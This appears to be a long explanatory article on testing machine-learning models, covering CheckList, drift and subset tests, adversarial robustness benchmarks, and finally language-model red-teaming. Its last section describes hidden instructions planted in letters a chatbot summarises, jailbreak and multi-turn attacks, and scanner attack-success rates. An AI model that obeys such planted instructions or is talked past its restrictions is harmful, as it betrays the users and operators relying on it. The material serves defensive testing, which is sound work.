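A minimum functionality test has no unaltered version for comparison. It is meant to isolate an ability by using sentences so simple that little else could go wrong, but another weakness can still cause a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time. If negation were the only problem, the two error rates should be similar. The first test alone would have led engineers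 to work on negation and overlook the model's association of doctors with men.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, with similar results in April 2020. Some of the failure rates were high:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random web address or user name (invariance) | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
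| Add a negative phrase (direction) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor" (minimum functionality) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (minimum functionality) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

These figures are out of date and do not describe the companies' current services. Even when they were measured, a rate of 100% applied only to sentences built on one pattern. All three services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that passing this very simple test does not prove the models are fair, only that they are not unfair enough to fail it.

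### Whether CheckList helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of these services. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time for about 20, and found many previously unknown bugs in a model it had already tested extensively. The researchers helped write the tests, and no comparison team spent five hours testing without CheckList, so it is unclear from this session how much of the success was due to CheckList.

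In a second study, which did have a comparison group, eighteen people with experience in language processing each had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six received a list of abilities to test, and six received the list and a tool that generates sentences from templates.

| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs worth fixing |
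|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Participants found most of the extra bugs with the list alone, without the templates. Knowing what to look for seems to have mattered more than producing many examples. Each group had only six people. Participants also rated the severity of their own bugs, although another person who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

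Goel and colleagues noted a year later that CheckList left open which test to run next. Their Robustness Gym also lets users combine kinds of test in one slice, such as by adding typing errors only to short reviews.

### Changes that alter the correct answer

The formula compares both predictions with the same answer Y, so it works only if T leaves the correct answer unchanged. CheckList imitates typing errors by swapping two neighbouring letters, which usually doesn't affect the answer. But the same swap turns "How do I start a diary?" into "How do I start a dairy?" Only the first question is a duplicate of "How do I begin keeping a journal?", so a model that labels it a duplicate should change its prediction for the second. An invariance test would count that change as a failure and pass a model that labels both questions duplicates.

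The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes a question's meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are different questions. They also tested pairs of questions that differed only in "before" and "after", such as one asking if it is unhealthy to eat before 10 p.m. and another asking if it is unhealthy to eat after 10 p.m. BERT wrongly treated 98% of these pairs as duplicates. Invariance tests cannot detect this fault, in which a model ignores an edit that changes the meaning.

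Tables have the same problem. Swapping two letters turns the country code AU (Australia) into UA (Ukraine). The bank knows that the Australian payment was genuine, but it has no label for the same payment from Ukraine.

If 3% of the altered inputs have a new correct answer but are still scored against the old one, a perfect model will appear to fail 3% of the time. A person can estimate this share by reading a sample of the altered inputs. The sample should include cases the model passed, because a wrong expected answer can also make a mistake count as a pass.

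### Subsets that differ in more than their name

A subset of examples that all contain a difficulty may not test whether a model can handle it. A film review that contains "not" may also contain "dull" or "tedious", and a model can classify it correctly from those words even if it ignores the negation. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on film-review sentences that contained a negation. Yet BERT failed 84.8% of CheckList's sentences with a negation at the end. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of those, but 30.2% of sentences in which neutral words separated the negation from the praise it negated.

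Testing on a subset can also make a harmless feature look like a weakness. Suppose the bank's model is 99% accurate on domestic payments and 90% accurate on foreign ones, whatever device the customer uses. If 10% of desktop payments and 50% of mobile payments are foreign, accuracy is 98.1% on desktops and 94.5% on mobile devices. A subset test would report a weakness on mobile devices, and engineers could spend weeks on the mobile app without finding a fault.

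Comparing domestic payments only with domestic ones, and foreign only with foreign, would remove the difference, but this is possible only because the bank recorded the country. The engine could also change the device field on existing payments and score them again. This isolates the model's use of the field but leaves out everything else that distinguishes mobile customers. The bank can use the subset test to find which customers get worse results, and the altered field to check whether the model's use of that field is the reason.

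### Failures where two groups or two changes meet

A model can pass a test on each of two groups and fail on the cases that belong to both. For example, 10,000 payments might include 5,000 from mobile devices and 2,000 from abroad, with 200 in both groups. The model might be 60% accurate on those 200 and 98% accurate on the rest.

| Payments | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 97.2% |
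| Mobile | 5,000 | 96.5% |
| Foreign | 2,000 | 94.2% |
| Mobile and foreign | 200 | 60.0% |

If a subset can fall up to five points below the overall figure and still pass, mobile payments and foreign payments both pass, and the suite misses the 40% error rate among payments that are both mobile and foreign. Testing that overlap would reveal the problem. But overlaps of three or four features often contain only a handful of payments, too few to distinguish a weak model from bad luck.

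Two changes can also be harmless separately and harmful together. The bank's model may use the city to work out where a payment came from and fall back on the country if the city is missing. Deleting either field then costs little, while deleting both removes all information about location. For two changes A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

If accuracy falls by 0.2 points without the city, 0.3 points without the country and 12 points without both, the interaction is the remaining 11.5 points. Interactions can also be negative, as when blurring an image removes some of the noise that an earlier change added.

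Measuring how two changes interact takes four runs: with neither change, with each change alone and with both. D'Amour and colleagues tested 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They first shifted the recorded time of day, then also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models performed worst and differed most with both changes present. However, they did not report a run with only the blood tests removed, so the additional harm may have come from that change alone rather than from an interaction. The time shift did not isolate a single factor either, because kidney function varies over the day.

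### Several measures of a small change

Even "a small change to the image" covers several axes. Tests for deliberate attacks limit how far the attacker may alter an image, and they measure this distance with a formula called a norm. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1. If dᵢ is the change to the i-th number, three common norms are:

- ℓ∞, the largest single change, max |dᵢ|;
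- ℓ2, the ordinary geometric distance, √(Σ dᵢ²);
- ℓ1, the sum of all the changes, Σ |dᵢ|.

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 0.03 gives an ℓ∞ of only 0.03 but an ℓ1 of about 92. Changing ten of them by 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ of 0.5 and an ℓ1 of 5. A model that resists small changes to every number may therefore still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

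*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten image classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, all trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Their robust accuracy, the share of images they still classify correctly under attack, was 12.3 points lower when averaged across several norms than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. The gap between the average and the worst norm is therefore 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 23.5.

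The exact figures deserve little weight. A tester can make any norm look worst by allowing larger changes under it, and Talluri used several limits for each norm without matching them across norms. The ℓ1 results come from a single attack method, and a stronger attack might find more failures. The paper, a preprint by one author, breaks down results by norm for only four of the ten models. It also describes a model that passes a 40% threshold under ℓ∞ and gets a worse rating after its robust accuracy drops 23.5 points, but that drop, from 70.7% to 47.2%, would still leave it above the threshold.

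Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a peer-reviewed 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, though that result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were. Both comparisons support the more modest conclusion that passing under one norm does not show that a model would pass under another, so reports should include the norm and the limit with each result.

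### Adding combined tests

One reply to these problems is to add tests that combine changes. This works for selected combinations, but nobody can run them all. The 42 kinds of damage in *VLM-RobustBench*, each at three strengths, give 126 single tests. The number of combinations grows quickly:

| Changes at once | Choices of damage | Strengths per choice | Tests | Time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
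| 1 | 42 | 3 | 126 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 861 | 9 | 7,749 | 5 days |
| 3 | 11,480 | 27 | 309,960 | 7 months |

There are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible combinations of all sizes. The order of the changes can also matter, because blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. If 1% of harmless combinations fail by chance, the pairs alone produce about 77 false alarms.

If an engine applies ten changes to an image at once and the model fails, the engineers do not know which pair of changes is responsible, and the image may be unrecognisable even to a person. Combining the changes could save time, since ten changes contain 45 pairs, but the engineers would have to remove them one by one to find the cause of a failure, so they would still need tests that isolate a single change.

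*TESTNAV* (2026) notes that ImageNet-C applies each kind of damage separately and that CheckList tests abilities largely in isolation. It proposes searching for harmful combinations, limited to a fixed number of tests. If the search finds none, harmful combinations may still exist among those it didn't try.

*M³-Test* (2026) measures what a shorter suite misses when both the image and the question can change. It takes the inputs the shorter suite accepted and counts the failures they still produce in the full library of combined changes. The library must therefore be small enough to run in full at least once.

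Testers can also choose combinations that have a common cause. In a dark room, a camera may use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and a higher light sensitivity, which adds noise, so blur and noise appear together. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) therefore varies causes such as lighting and camera settings, using a model of how they affect the image. In its experiments, a classifier's robustness to one factor depended heavily on how the factors were related in the setting under test. The bank can apply the same reasoning without a formal model. If an old payment terminal tends to lose the shop type and the city together, the bank should test that pair before thousands of others that no known fault produces.

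## Tests for models that classify or predict

The five main types of test for predictive models cover abnormal inputs, drift, performance on subsets of the data, transformed inputs and deliberate manipulation. The first three mainly use cases already in the operator's data, while the last two create new ones.

### Abnormal inputs

The engine first works out from the reference set which values are normal. It then counts the rows of the evaluation set that contain abnormal values and estimates whether these make the model less accurate. Robust Intelligence documents rules for several kinds of abnormal value:

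- An outlier is an extreme number. One rule sets the limits three standard deviations from the mean. If customers have a mean age of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, ages below 15 or above 75 are outliers.
- An unseen category, such as a new country, also counts as abnormal.
- A missing value is most likely to cause trouble in a column that was always complete in the reference set, because the model has had no chance to learn how to do without it.

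Two normal values can also form an abnormal pair. Robust Intelligence's *Image Classification Tests* gives the example of a dataset where half the rows have the country "US" and a fifth have the time zone "Central European Time". If country and time zone were unrelated, the two values would occur together in 10% of rows. The engine treats the pair as inconsistent if it occurs at less than a fiftieth of that rate, or in under 0.2% of rows.

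The engine estimates the harm from outliers as it did for the unseen operating systems. In an example from Robust Intelligence, it examined a column of payment amounts and inferred a normal range from about −30 to 4,396. Only two payments lay outside that range, too few to compare with the rest, so the engine put outliers into a sample of other payments. Accuracy stayed at 96.0%. The column failed the test, but there was no sign in the experiment that outliers hurt the model.

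This kind of test misses wrong values that fall within the normal range. Suppose the bank uses the same limits for amounts in euros, and a partner company starts sending cents. A payment of 40 euros arrives as 4,000, which is inside the range. The engine flags only payments above about 44 euros, so a partner that sells coffee could send wrong amounts for months without being detected. An amount of −20 would also pass, although it makes no sense for a purchase.

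The default settings also leave some missing values untested. Robust Intelligence's engine deletes values only from columns that had none missing in the reference set. If the shop type was missing from ten of several million past payments, the engine skips that column, even though the model will have learned almost nothing about missing shop types from ten examples.

### Drift and the population stability index

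A drift test compares the distribution of a column, the labels or the predictions in the reference set with the distribution in newer data. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If pᵢ is the share of category i in the reference set and qᵢ its share in the newer data, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

A category whose share has not changed adds zero. Any other category adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The PSI is the sum of the divergences in both directions, so swapping the two datasets does not change it. For numbers such as payment amounts, the engine first divides the values into ranges and treats each range as a category.

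Suppose the reference set contains 100 cases with one label and 200 with the other, and the newer data contain 25 and 150.

| Label | Reference set | Newer data | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 (33.3%) | 25 (14.3%) | 0.161 |
| Second | 200 (66.7%) | 150 (85.7%) | 0.048 |
| Total | 300 | 175 | 0.209 |

The exact value is (4/21) ln 3, or about 0.209. Robust Intelligence gives 0.201 for the same counts. The error doesn't change the result in the company's example, because the test fails for any value above 0.1.

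The formula has no finite value if a category is absent from one of the datasets, so the software has to merge categories or add a small count to each.

The choice of measure can decide whether a test passes. For missing values, Robust Intelligence uses a significance test instead of the PSI. In its example, 100 of 2,000 values are missing in the reference set and 100 of 1,500 in the newer data, a rise from 5.0% to 6.7%. The p-value is 0.0425, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. With a limit of 0.05, the test fails. The PSI for the same change is only 0.005, because it measures the size of a change, not its statistical significance.

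Drift can lower a model's accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. If the share of the bank's payments made by debit card falls from a third to a seventh, and the rest are made by credit card, the PSI is again 0.209. The effect on accuracy depends on how well the model handles each kind of card.

| Accuracy on debit cards | Accuracy on credit cards | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after |
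|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 92% | 98% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| 98% | 92% | 94.0% | 92.9% |

Robust Intelligence's engine rates the severity of drift in a column by both the size of the change and its estimated effect on the model.

A model can also get worse while the data barely drift. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 payments take place at night, including all 100 frauds, and the model has learned to give night-time payments higher fraud scores. If the fraudsters then switch to daytime and everyone else behaves as before, the model may miss every fraud. But the share of night-time payments falls only from 20% to 19%, which gives a PSI of about 0.0006.

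Once labels arrive, the engine can detect this by checking whether the relationship between a column and the label has changed. Robust Intelligence offers a test that compares their correlation in the two datasets, but its documentation is inconsistent. In its example, the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.8 with a p-value of 0.15, and the test fails even though the p-value limit is 0.05.

### Subset performance

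For a subset test, the engine groups the dataset's rows using one column. It groups them by value if the column holds categories, such as countries, and by quantile if it holds numbers, for example into four ranges with equal numbers of payments. It then compares the model's performance on each group with its performance on the whole dataset.

Two useful measures for the bank are

recall = frauds held / all frauds,

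false positive rate = genuine payments held / all genuine payments.

They can reveal differences that accuracy hides:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Frauds | 100 | 100 |
| Frauds held | 90 | 40 |
| Genuine payments held | 140 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The model makes 150 errors in each country, so an accuracy test shows no difference. A recall test shows that the model misses 60% of frauds in country B. The model holds customers' genuine payments more often in country A than in country B.

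If the subsets are groups of people, these comparisons also serve as fairness tests. Researchers call equal recall "equal opportunity" and equal false positive rates "predictive equality". Another fairness test, demographic parity, doesn't use the labels and compares how often the model gives each group a positive prediction. By default, Robust Intelligence's version fails a group if its rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. This limit comes from a US rule of thumb on discrimination in hiring.

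Demographic parity can penalise a model that makes no mistakes. If 1% of payments in one country and 2% in another are fraudulent, a perfect model holds 1% of payments in the first and 2% in the second. The ratio of these rates is 50%, so the model fails the test. Robust Intelligence recommends the test for cases where the rates ought to be equal even if the recorded rates differ. An employer might decide that this applies to job applicants, but the bank has little reason to hold equal shares of payments from countries with different fraud rates.

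A model that isn't given a characteristic such as sex still needs these tests, because it may infer the characteristic from other columns, such as a customer's title. Robust Intelligence includes a test that trains a simple model to predict the protected characteristic from the remaining columns. High accuracy shows that those columns contain the information, but not that the bank's model uses it. To compare results for the two groups, the engine still needs a dataset that records each customer's sex.

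Splitting by quantile can hide a weakness in a narrow range of values. Suppose terminals ask for a PIN for payments above 50 euros, and fraudsters favour amounts just below that. One of the four ranges contains 2,500 payments, 50 of them between 45 and 50 euros. If the model is 40% accurate on those 50 and 98% accurate on the others, its accuracy in the range is 96.8%. To find the weakness, someone at the bank would have to think of testing payments between 45 and 50 euros separately.

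Robust Intelligence offers intersectional tests for overlapping groups, such as black women. These tests cover pairs of columns, but only those that the user has marked as protected. They would not find the bank's problem with payments that are both mobile and foreign unless the bank marked device type and country as protected.

### Typing errors and swapped names

For a transformation test, the engine changes a sample of inputs by a fixed rule and measures how the model's performance or predictions change. Robust Intelligence's *Text Classification Tests* illustrates several rules with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog":

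| Rule | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Swap letters | "Teh quick bornw fox ujmpde over the lazy dog" |
| Imitate scanning errors | "Th3 quick br0wn fox jumped over the 1azy d0g" |
| Replace words with synonyms | "The fast brown fox leaped over the lazy dog" |
| Replace words with related words | "the fast brown pigeon leaped over the white dog" |

The last rule replaces "fox" with "pigeon", so the correct answer may change as well. The examples also make the tests look harsher than they are, because by default each rule applies to 5% of the words in a text, which is less than one word in a sentence this short.

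Other rules work as invariance tests. Robust Intelligence replaces names from one list with names from another, so that "Amy is a good student" becomes "Adrian is a good student". It does the same with high-income and low-income countries.

Suppose the bank uses a text model to decide which customer complaints are urgent. The engine takes 1,000 complaints that contain a man's name, replaces the name with a woman's and runs the model again. The result changes for 30 complaints, with 24 moving from urgent to not urgent and 6 moving the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests, so the model probably treats complaints from women as less urgent. The overall share of urgent complaints falls by only 1.8 percentage points, which would be easy to miss in an average.

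Random typing errors are a poor test of deliberate misspelling. Suppose a spam filter relies heavily on the word "prize". If the engine alters five random words in a 100-word message, it changes "prize" only 5% of the time, so the filter may pass the test easily. But a spammer who knows about the weakness will write "pr1ze" every time.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

Image tests work the same way, with damage such as blur, noise, lower contrast or artificial rain. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned this approach into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It contains 15 kinds of damage at five strengths each, for a total of 75 corruptions (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

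Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate at strength s of damage c, and let A(s, c) be the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the same images. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c),

and the mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 kinds of damage. If a model's error rates under blur are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, they add up to 250. If AlexNet's add up to 400, the model's corruption error for blur is 62.5%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the kinds of damage that are hard for every model from dominating the average.

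A model can lower its mean corruption error just by classifying clean images better. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images. This comes closer to measuring how much corruption increases a model's errors.

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions because models at the time were trained mostly on clean photographs. Newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good score on ImageNet-C may now mean only that a model was trained on similar images.

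The replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs, another covers it with stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares in a chessboard pattern. The benchmark applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 images in each of 16 classes, which gives 131,040 images. It separates models trained on web images better than other benchmarks do. The scores of nine such models had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on average on the other benchmarks.

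Li and colleagues also tested 19 people under laboratory conditions. The best models matched or outperformed the best people, whereas people had outperformed models on earlier tests of this kind.

The stickers and shapes in LAION-C also hide part of the object, so low scores alone do not prove that its images are unfamiliar to models. As further evidence, Li and colleagues compared the features that an image model extracts from each dataset and found that LAION-C lies further from typical web images than ImageNet-C does. But LAION-C's distortions are deliberately unrealistic, so a hospital that wants to know how well its model works with a scratched lens would learn more from ImageNet-C's blur, or from photographs taken through such a lens.

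ImageNet-C's method remains in use, for example in *VLM-RobustBench*, and researchers still report results on CIFAR-10-C, a version with smaller pictures.

### Deliberate manipulation

In a manipulation test, the engine looks for the change that worsens each prediction most. The simplest version changes only one column. For a genuine payment, the engine searches for the value that raises the fraud score most, and for a fraudulent payment, the value that lowers it most. The result is the average change in score over a sample of payments.

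The search can be unbounded or bounded. Robust Intelligence gives the example of an age column with values from 0 to 120. An unbounded search can change a person's age to any value in that range. A search bounded to 10% of the range can change it by at most 12 years.

Suppose a fraudulent payment of 900 euros scores 0.92, and amounts in the bank's data range from 0 to 4,400 euros. An unbounded search finds that the score drops to 0.15 at 20 euros. A search bounded to changes of 10% of the range covers amounts from 460 to 1,340 euros, and finds a score of 0.74 at 480 euros. Both scores are below 0.8, so the bank no longer holds the payment. The second change is more worrying, because the fraudster still gets more than half the money.

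The results vary widely between columns. In Robust Intelligence's *Adversarial Attacks*, changing one column of a fraud model moved the score by 0.191 on average, above the warning limit of 0.05, so the column failed with medium severity. In another of the company's examples, the device type column passed with an average change of only 0.006.

An average over a few rows can hide a serious weakness. Both examples used ten rows. If one fraud's score fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and the other nine scores stayed the same, the average change would be 0.04 and the column would pass, although one fraud in ten could go undetected.

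Searching several columns at once finds more failures but takes far more work. If the engine may change any five of the bank's seven columns and tries ten values for each, there are 2.1 million combinations for a single payment. Many of these combinations are impossible, such as a payment in Paris with Japan as its country. A fraudster can't use them, so failures on them are weak evidence of fraud risk.

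One of Robust Intelligence's tests for text models inserts zero-width characters, which change the model's input but are invisible to a reader. Another searches for a meaningless phrase that shifts the predictions for a whole batch of texts. In the company's example, the test puts "the why y could" in front of "I am happy!" An attacker who finds such a phrase can reuse it on many texts.

These searches miss attacks that involve more than one input. A fraudster can split a 900-euro purchase into nine payments of 100 euros, but the engine changes one row at a time, so it never tests the nine payments together. The bank would have to build that sequence itself to test it.

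### Why a weak search makes a model look robust

Suppose 1% of the possible values in a column would get a particular fraud past the model. An engine that tries ten values at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one such value, and with 500 tries the chance is 99%. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, but the shorter search usually reports no failure.

The same problem affects robust accuracy. The true figure is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. A test measures the share for which the search found no change that causes an error. Every failure it finds is real, but it may miss others, so

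true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Testing every possible change to an image is impossible. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a common research dataset, consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. If each value may move by up to 8 in either direction, it has 17 options, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one photograph.

Most searches therefore use the model's gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each colour value would affect the loss. The search changes the image a little in the direction that increases the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats. This requires access to the model's inner workings. If the model's design makes the gradient misleading or close to zero, the search can find no harmful changes even though some exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking.

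A developer who tests a new defence can unintentionally overestimate its robustness by running the attack with too few steps or a step size that suits other models. Before 2020, papers also used different attacks, so readers could not tell whether one model was more robust than another or had only faced a weaker attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein addressed this in 2020 with AutoAttack, which runs four searches with fixed settings:

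- APGD-CE follows the gradient of the usual training loss and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a different loss, which still gives useful directions when the model is extremely confident.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and needs only the model's output scores, so a masked gradient does not stop it.

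An image counts as robust only if all four searches fail, so adding a search can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models. Talluri reports that the earlier evaluations had often overestimated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench then adopted AutoAttack for its leaderboard, which records each model's accuracy on clean images, its accuracy under attack, its design and whether the developers used extra training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 models, published from 2018 to 2024, from the leaderboard's list for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 in each colour value. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reported that a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues was at the top of that list.

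The limit on the size of the changes matters as much as the search. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the most reliable evaluation to date and reports results at several limits. One small network trained on attacked images kept 47% accuracy when each colour value could move by up to 8, but only 22% at 16 and 11% at 32. A high leaderboard position at a limit of 8 therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to larger changes or changes of a different kind.

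Running the full set of searches also takes a lot of computing time. To reduce it, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images. The accuracies came out about 0.5% higher than on the leaderboard, which is enough to matter if two models are nearly tied.

Standard AutoAttack does not suit models that behave partly at random, because the gradient differs each time. The AutoAttack-rand variant averages the gradient over repeated runs. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used it to test a new kind of image classifier that starts each run from a random internal state. The new model's accuracy fell from 86.81% on clean images to 76.63% under attack, while an ordinary network's fell from 82.17% to 0.31%.

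They then tried other searches on the new model:

| Search | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Gradient search, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| Gradient search, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| Gradient search, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| Gradient search, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack-rand | 76.63% |
| Images altered to fool a different network | 70.59% |

With ten steps instead of 100, the gradient search would have made the model look almost four points more robust. The last row is more troubling because that attack did more damage than the gradient search, even though the researchers used no information about the new model to produce the images. Such an attack should be weaker than a search that follows the model's own gradient, so the result suggests that the gradient search missed harmful changes. If an image counted as robust only when the model classified it correctly under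 every attack, the model's robust accuracy could be at most 70.59%.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack-rand does not give a worst-case figure and that stronger attacks may lower it further. They also argue that Square Attack's weaker result suggests the gradients are not masked, since masking would usually make it the stronger attack. This is some evidence against masking, but it does not explain why images made for another network worked better.

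Operators of tabular models have less research to rely on. *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes attacks on tables as relatively little studied and notes that most existing benchmarks concern images. A small change to every pixel of an image can escape the human eye, but there is no such visual test for whether a change to a table is small. Replacing France with Belgium alters one cell, yet a bank clerk may notice it at once. The bank therefore has to decide which columns a fraudster can change and by how much, and check how thoroughly the engine searched. The device-type example that passed with an average change of 0.006 used a sample of ten rows and a search count of ten, according to its stored settings.

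## Tests for language models and the software built on them

The bank can check its fraud model against labels, because every payment was either fraudulent or genuine. Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot, and a customer asks what to do about a lost card. The chatbot could acceptably give a phone number, offer to block the card or ask which card is missing, so an engine can't score the reply by comparing it with one stored answer. It needs a detector, as in garak, to classify the reply as a failure or not under the bank's policy on what the chatbot may do.

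Because replies to the same prompt vary, the failure rate also depends on how many times the engine sends each prompt. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 10% chance of causing a failure each time it is sent. If the engine sends each prompt once, it will find about ten failures, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts that the detector counts as failures) is about 10%. If the engine sends each prompt ten times and counts a prompt as failed when any reply fails, the rate rises to about 65% for the same model. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per prompt and the rule for combining them.

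### What the tests look for

Most tests of language models cover one of five axes.

| Axis | What the engine does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Sends questions that have a false premise or no knowable answer | The response states something false with confidence |
| Data leakage | Tries to obtain training data or confidential documents | The response contains the protected text |
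| Hidden instructions | Puts an instruction in a document that the model has to read | The model follows the instruction |
| Harmful content | Requests insults, scam messages, malicious code and the like | The response contains what the policy forbids |
| Sensitivity to rewording | Sends the same question in different words | The answer changes in substance |

An engine can easily detect a false claim if it can look up the truth, as garak does with the names of software packages. For other topics, testers can choose questions to which almost any definite answer is risky. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 100 such questions, such as whether a chain of connecting flights exists under conditions the user has made up.

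A model can leak training data that it has memorised, or text from documents that the application passes to it during a conversation. The bank can test for the second kind of leak by adding an invented customer to a test copy of its records and searching the chatbot's replies for that customer's account number.

Hidden instructions are a risk for any chatbot that reads letters, emails or web pages. For example, a model that summarizes letters for a bank receives the bank's instructions and the customer's letter as one text, so it may follow instructions in the letter. The test engine can check for this by adding a harmless instruction to the letter, such as to end the summary with a certain word, and seeing whether the word appears.

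A rewording test needs the control for random answers described earlier. If the chatbot gives the same advice in 97% of cases when the engine repeats a question exactly, and in 85% when the engine rewords it, rewording accounts for 12 of the 15 points of inconsistency. The engine also needs a detector for whether two differently worded replies give the same advice.

### Word matching, classifiers and judges

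The simplest detectors search a response for particular words. Some look for signs of failure, such as a phrase that appears only if the attack has worked. Others look for signs of a refusal and treat its absence as a failure, so they may also count a nonsensical reply as a failure. Word matching takes little compute, always scores the same response the same way and lets an engineer see why a response failed. It works well for exact strings such as the invented account number. But Derczynski and colleagues point out that such a detector finds only one known problem and does not generalise to new ones.

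String matching ignores context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a response in which the model declared itself willing to produce unethical content. Another detector searched for a certain name followed by a colon and missed a response that had the name without the colon.

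A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, for instance as toxic or harmless. It can recognise an insult that isn't on any list, but it may do badly on text unlike its training examples, such as text in another language or the garbled replies that some attacks produce.

The third option is to use a language model as a judge. It receives the response, often with the prompt and the policy, and returns a verdict. Testers can change the policy by rewriting a paragraph, and the judge can add an explanation, which helps engineers find errors. Brokman and colleagues describe one such error, in which a response contained both a refusal and the forbidden information. The judge mentioned the information in its explanation, but it treated any refusal as decisive and so ruled that the attack had failed.

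In another example, a second language model wrote the judge's requirements, including one that the chatbot offer users a way to report problems. The chatbot properly refused to help with hacking, but the judge counted the refusal as a failure because it offered no way to report problems.

### Four scanners on four models

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran four open-source scanners on four language models. The scanners were Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval, Giskard's scanner and garak, which is linked to Nvidia. The tests used 5,475 prompts in total, which the researchers grouped into five categories. Jailbreak tests use prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, and multi-turn tests do this over a whole conversation. Gradient-based tests use text that a program has optimised to cause a failure. Context and continuation tests check for problems such as stereotypes and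 implausible claims, and code tests check for malicious or insecure programs.

The four middle columns give the attack success rate each scanner reported. The last column gives the range of detector errors across the four models.

| Scanner and category | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Detector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% | 10.7–17.2% |
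| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 48% | 36% | 51% | 50% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 11% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak, code | 252 | 74% | 46% | 82% | 65% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT, jailbreak | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 31% | 9% | 19% | 45% | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 3.1–12.6% |
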